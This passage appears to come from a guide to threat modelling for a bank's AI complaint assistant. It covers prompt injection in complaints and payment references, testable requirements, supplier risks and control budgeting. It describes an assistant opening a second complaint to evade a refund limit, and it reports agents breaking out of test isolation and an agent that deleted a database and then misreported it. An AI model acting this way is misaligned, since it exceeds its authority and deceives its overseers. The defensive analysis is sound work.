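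Prompt injection will be particularly hard to detect in customer complaints. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) observes that the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering rather than crude commands to ignore earlier instructions. Honest complaints also try to persuade the bank to pay, often with an emotional story and a claim about what an employee promised. A filter strict enough to stop every manipulative message would probably block many genuine complaints.

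### Six rows of the table

The team writes its requirements so that someone can test each one.

| Threat | Business asset and criterion | System asset | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-01 A customer persuades the assistant to refund more than the policy allows | Delegated authority: integrity | Payment service | The service shall refuse any refund from the assistant above €50 and any second refund on the same complaint | Send both kinds of request directly to the service; no money may move |
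| T-02 A fraudster hides instructions in a payment reference to obtain a customer's details | Replies: confidentiality | Reply tool | The tool shall deliver replies only to the secure inbox of the customer who complained, and shall remove links and images | Request delivery to three other addresses and put a link in a fourth reply; all three deliveries must fail and the link must disappear |
| T-03 A customer gets the assistant to record a fee waiver that the bank never granted | Memory: integrity | Memory store | The store shall accept only decisions and amounts copied from the complaints database | Ask the assistant in 20 different ways to remember a waiver; none may reach the store |
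| T-04 An employee leaves an old refund policy in the document folder | Retrieved documents: integrity | Policy search | The search shall return only documents that have an owner's approval and a review date in the future | Add one unapproved and one expired document, then search for their exact titles; neither may appear |
| T-05 A contractor finds the payment credential in a stored prompt | Tool credentials: confidentiality | Prompt assembler | No credential shall appear in a prompt, note or log | Use a dummy credential for a week, then search all three for it |
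| T-06 A false claim leads the assistant to recommend a large refund, and a handler approves it unchecked | Actions: integrity | Complaint handlers | The approval screen shall show the fee and policy from the bank's own records, and hide the recommendation until the handler has entered a decision | Mix 20 unjustified claims into a month's work; handlers must reject at least 18 |

T-04 has no attacker. The harm would be real all the same, because customers would lose refunds that the current policy promises them.

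Most of these requirements apply to the tools rather than the model. The payment service, for example, can enforce T-01 regardless of what the model has read. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* lists excessive privileges as one cause of tool misuse, and an unlimited payment credential is a clear example of such a privilege.

The system prompt has no row of its own. The team records that it contains no secrets and that two employees must approve every change to it. The new OWASP list replaces the 2025 edition's entry for system prompt leakage with one for exposure of hidden context. The wider term suits the bank because its hidden context also includes private notes. T-02 limits where the assistant can send those notes.

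### Applicability when a supplier provides the model

The bank can't inspect the model or the servers that run it, so the team decides which outcome fits each threat and records a reason.

| Threat | Outcome | Reason and next step |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Applies | Outsiders can put text in the prompt, and the bank controls the tools that the model can reach |
| Someone poisoned the model during training | Applies through the supplier | Ask who could change the training data and how the supplier tested the result |
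| The supplier changes the model without notice | Applies through the supplier | Ask for a fixed version and 30 days' notice of any change |
| The supplier trains its models on customers' messages | Unknown | The contract allows use "to improve the service"; the bank's lawyer must get a written explanation within two weeks |
| Someone steals the model's parameters | Does not apply | The supplier would bear the loss; attackers could practise on a stolen copy, but they can already practise on the supplier's public service |
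| Someone makes the assistant run harmful code | Does not apply | The current list of tools contains nothing that runs code |

The supplier says it has trained the model to resist prompt injection. The bank should welcome this but should not change the first outcome. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is unlikely ever to be fully "solved". OpenAI sells such models, so it has little reason to exaggerate the problem.

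The "unknown" threat is urgent because messages are rated level 3. Until the lawyer answers, the team assumes the supplier trains on them, and the assembler removes addresses and telephone numbers before sending anything out.

### Scoring three risks and spending €20,000

The team scores T-01, T-02 and T-03 with the formula and scales from the boiler company's assessment. The highest level on that likelihood scale was ten attempts a year, but the bank expects about 100 customers a year to try for an improper refund, so the team adds a level 5.

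| Risk | Likelihood | Vulnerability | Impact | Score | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-01 Excessive refunds | 5 | 3 | 2 | 14 | 100 × 50% × €900 = €45,000 |
| T-02 Leaked details | 3 | 3 | 3 | 15 | 1 × 50% × €40,000 = €20,000 |
| T-03 False notes | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 | 10 × 90% × €300 = €2,700 |

The €900 is an average. Most customers who succeeded would gain less than €100, but a few might take thousands. For T-03, the team assumes that a customer would get six improper refunds of €50 before anyone noticed. The three scores are almost equal, but the first risk would cost the bank nearly 17 times as much as the third, so the team uses money to compare controls. It also requires every risk to score 10 or less, because money can't adequately represent what might happen if a violent person obtained an address.

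Four controls are available:

| Control | Yearly cost | Saving if used alone | Net benefit if used alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits in the payment service | €6,000 | €42,500 | €36,500 |
| Restricted reply tool | €8,000 | €18,000 | €10,000 |
| Memory limited to database records | €2,000 | €2,550 | €550 |
| Filter for manipulative text | €12,000 | €40,200 | €28,200 |

The team estimates that the filter would reduce all three risks, lowering the chance of success from 50% to 20% for T-01 and T-02, and from 90% to 50% for T-03.

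A budget of €20,000 would cover the two controls with the highest net benefit, the payment limits and the filter, which together cost €18,000 and save €57,200. The other three controls save more, €63,050, and cost only €16,000. The filter saves less alongside the payment limits than it does by itself because much of its saving comes from preventing large refunds, which the limits already prevent. Adding the filter to the other three controls would save less than €3,000 more and exceed the budget.

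Comparing maximum scores leads to the same choice. With the payment limits and the filter, T-02 would still score (3 + 2 − 1) × 3 = 12. The restricted reply tool lowers T-02's vulnerability to 1 and its score to 9. The payment limits lower the impact of T-01 from 2 to 1 and its score to 7, although they don't make customers less persuasive. T-03 falls to 8. The remaining €4,000 pays for the approval screen in T-06, and the bank's staff can address T-04 and T-05 by changing settings.

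In the OWASP announcement, Steve Wilson, who founded the list for language models, similarly recommends enforceable controls around what AI can access, decide and do. Whether to buy the filter still depends on the estimates. It would be worth buying if a successful manipulation cost the bank €900 even with the limits in place, perhaps because each one took days to investigate.

### When the assistant exceeds its authority

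Suppose an honest customer is owed €90. The system prompt tells the assistant to resolve complaints without a handler wherever possible. The assistant refunds €50, and the payment service refuses the rest. The assistant then opens a second complaint in the customer's name and refunds the other €40.

The bank had decided that a person must approve any claim above €50, but the assistant paid one without approval. Nobody attacked the bank, and the customer received the right amount. The new payment limits don't prevent such payments because they apply to each complaint separately. The team also missed this problem in its search for threats because it had left the tool for opening complaints off its list of sinks.

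ISSRM requires a threat agent for every threat, and it isn't obvious what counts as one here. Mayer's definition mentions people and natural forces, and software is neither. On a strict reading, the assistant can only be a system asset with a weakness, and the threat agent would have to be the employee who wrote the instruction.

A broader reading fits the purpose of the definition better. ISSRM doesn't require a threat agent to have intent, since a flood can be one, so the team need not decide whether software can have intent. The same entity can also be both a system asset and a threat agent. ISSRM treats employees as system assets, and an employee can be the threat agent in a theft. Foundjem and colleagues define an insider threat as one that usually comes from a trusted entity of the system, such as an employee. Sotiropoulos extends the idea to software and describes rogue agents as "autonomous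 insider threats".

The team treats the assistant as a threat agent because it chooses each step based on the previous result and may try another route after a refusal. The team therefore has to check every combination of tools that could produce the same payment, as it would for a human insider. One reasonable objection is that any program with a bug can cause harm, yet few analysts would call a faulty invoice program a threat agent. Such a program, however, tends to fail in the same way each time, so a single barrier can stop it.

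Listing the assistant as a threat agent doesn't blame it, just as listing a flood wouldn't blame the flood, so it doesn't excuse the bank or the supplier. The table should have a separate column for the person responsible for the assistant's permissions.

In July 2026, AI models in an internal security test at OpenAI bypassed the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes these as "dangerous actions that no human directed". Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their assigned tasks. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment (keeping a model's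 behaviour in line with its developers' intentions) as of security.

The best solution is to choose the assistant's role separately for each row. The team can ask whether the harm could still happen if everything in the prompt were honest:

| | T-01 | T-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Could it happen with honest input? | No | Yes |
| Threat agent | A customer | The assistant |
| Attack method | Persuasive text | Opening a second complaint to avoid the limit |
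| Vulnerability | The model follows the text, and the payment service trusts the model | The payment service counts refunds by complaint instead of by fee |
| Role of the assistant | Vulnerable system asset | Threat agent |

When the assistant is the threat agent, the vulnerability should be in another component, because otherwise the team would have nothing to fix except the model, which belongs to the supplier. T-07 leads to a requirement that the bank can meet: the payment service shall refund no more than €50 of any fee without a handler's approval, however many complaints mention it. To test this, the team gives the assistant 200 honest claims for single fees between €51 and €100 and checks that none results in full payment without approval.

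The question about honest input can be hard to answer after an incident, because a false note from months ago may have affected a decision that looks spontaneous. If the team can't rule this out, it should keep one row for each explanation, because cleaning the memory won't help if the assistant would have acted the same way without the note.

Estimating likelihood also needs different evidence, because a customer's motive helps an analyst guess how often people will attempt fraud but not how often the assistant will exceed its authority. The bank can instead count the requests that the tool gateway refuses. If 10,000 test complaints produced no refused requests, the same rule of thumb as for attacks that nobody has yet seen would still allow about 14 attempts among the bank's 48,000 complaints a year. This assumes that the test complaints resemble real ones and that the model stays the same.

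The gateway should write this log, and store it where the assistant can't alter it. Sotiropoulos describes an incident at Replit, a software company, in which an AI agent invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. According to Replit's chief executive, the agent then gave misleading answers about what had happened. A bank that relied on the assistant's own account of its actions could miss harmful actions that the assistant misreported.

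### When to revise the threat model

Microsoft calls threat modelling for AI an ongoing way of thinking rather than a one-time checklist, but a team also needs to know which changes should prompt it to revisit its threat model.

| Change | What the team repeats | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | Add it to the diagram, pair it with every source, and check it in combination with the existing tools | A tool for changing customers' addresses would add four pairs, and a fraudster could use it to redirect a bank card |
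| A new model version | Run all the tests again and revise the vulnerability ratings | The new model may reject false claims more often but follow instructions in payment references more readily |
| A new data source | Pair it with every sink, and check who can write to it | Complaints from social media would arrive without a login, so the bank wouldn't know whose account to open |
| A new supplier | Decide applicability again, and review the contract and every assumption about the model | The new supplier may keep messages for longer |
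| More authority | Revise the impact ratings and expected losses | If the bank raised the refund limit to €500, the remaining loss from T-01 could rise from €2,500 to €25,000 a year |
| A new attack, incident or catalogue edition | Look for threats that the table lacks | OWASP's 2026 list appeared in September |

A change to the assistant's authority is easy to miss because the diagram stays the same. An employee might raise the limit by editing one number, without seeing this as a change to the system. The bank can prevent this by having its deployment software reject any change to a tool, limit, model name or data source unless the change includes the number of a reviewed row in the threat table.

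Catalogues of threats to AI agents are changing quickly too. In April 2025, Microsoft's red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses, published a list of ways that agents fail. Its *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* describes the first version as largely forward-looking and revises it after a year of testing. When the bank reviews its highest risks every six months, it should therefore also review the threat catalogues it uses, even if nobody has changed the assistant.

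Some revisions need to cover only part of the threat model. After a model update, the asset list and diagram usually still hold, and the payment service will block a €60 refund as reliably as before. The team can start with the controls that depend on the model's behaviour, such as the assistant's recommendations to handlers. A new supplier requires much more work, because the bank's test results and its reasons for trusting the old model no longer apply. If the supplier replaces a model without notice, the bank should send all refunds to handlers until it has repeated the tests.
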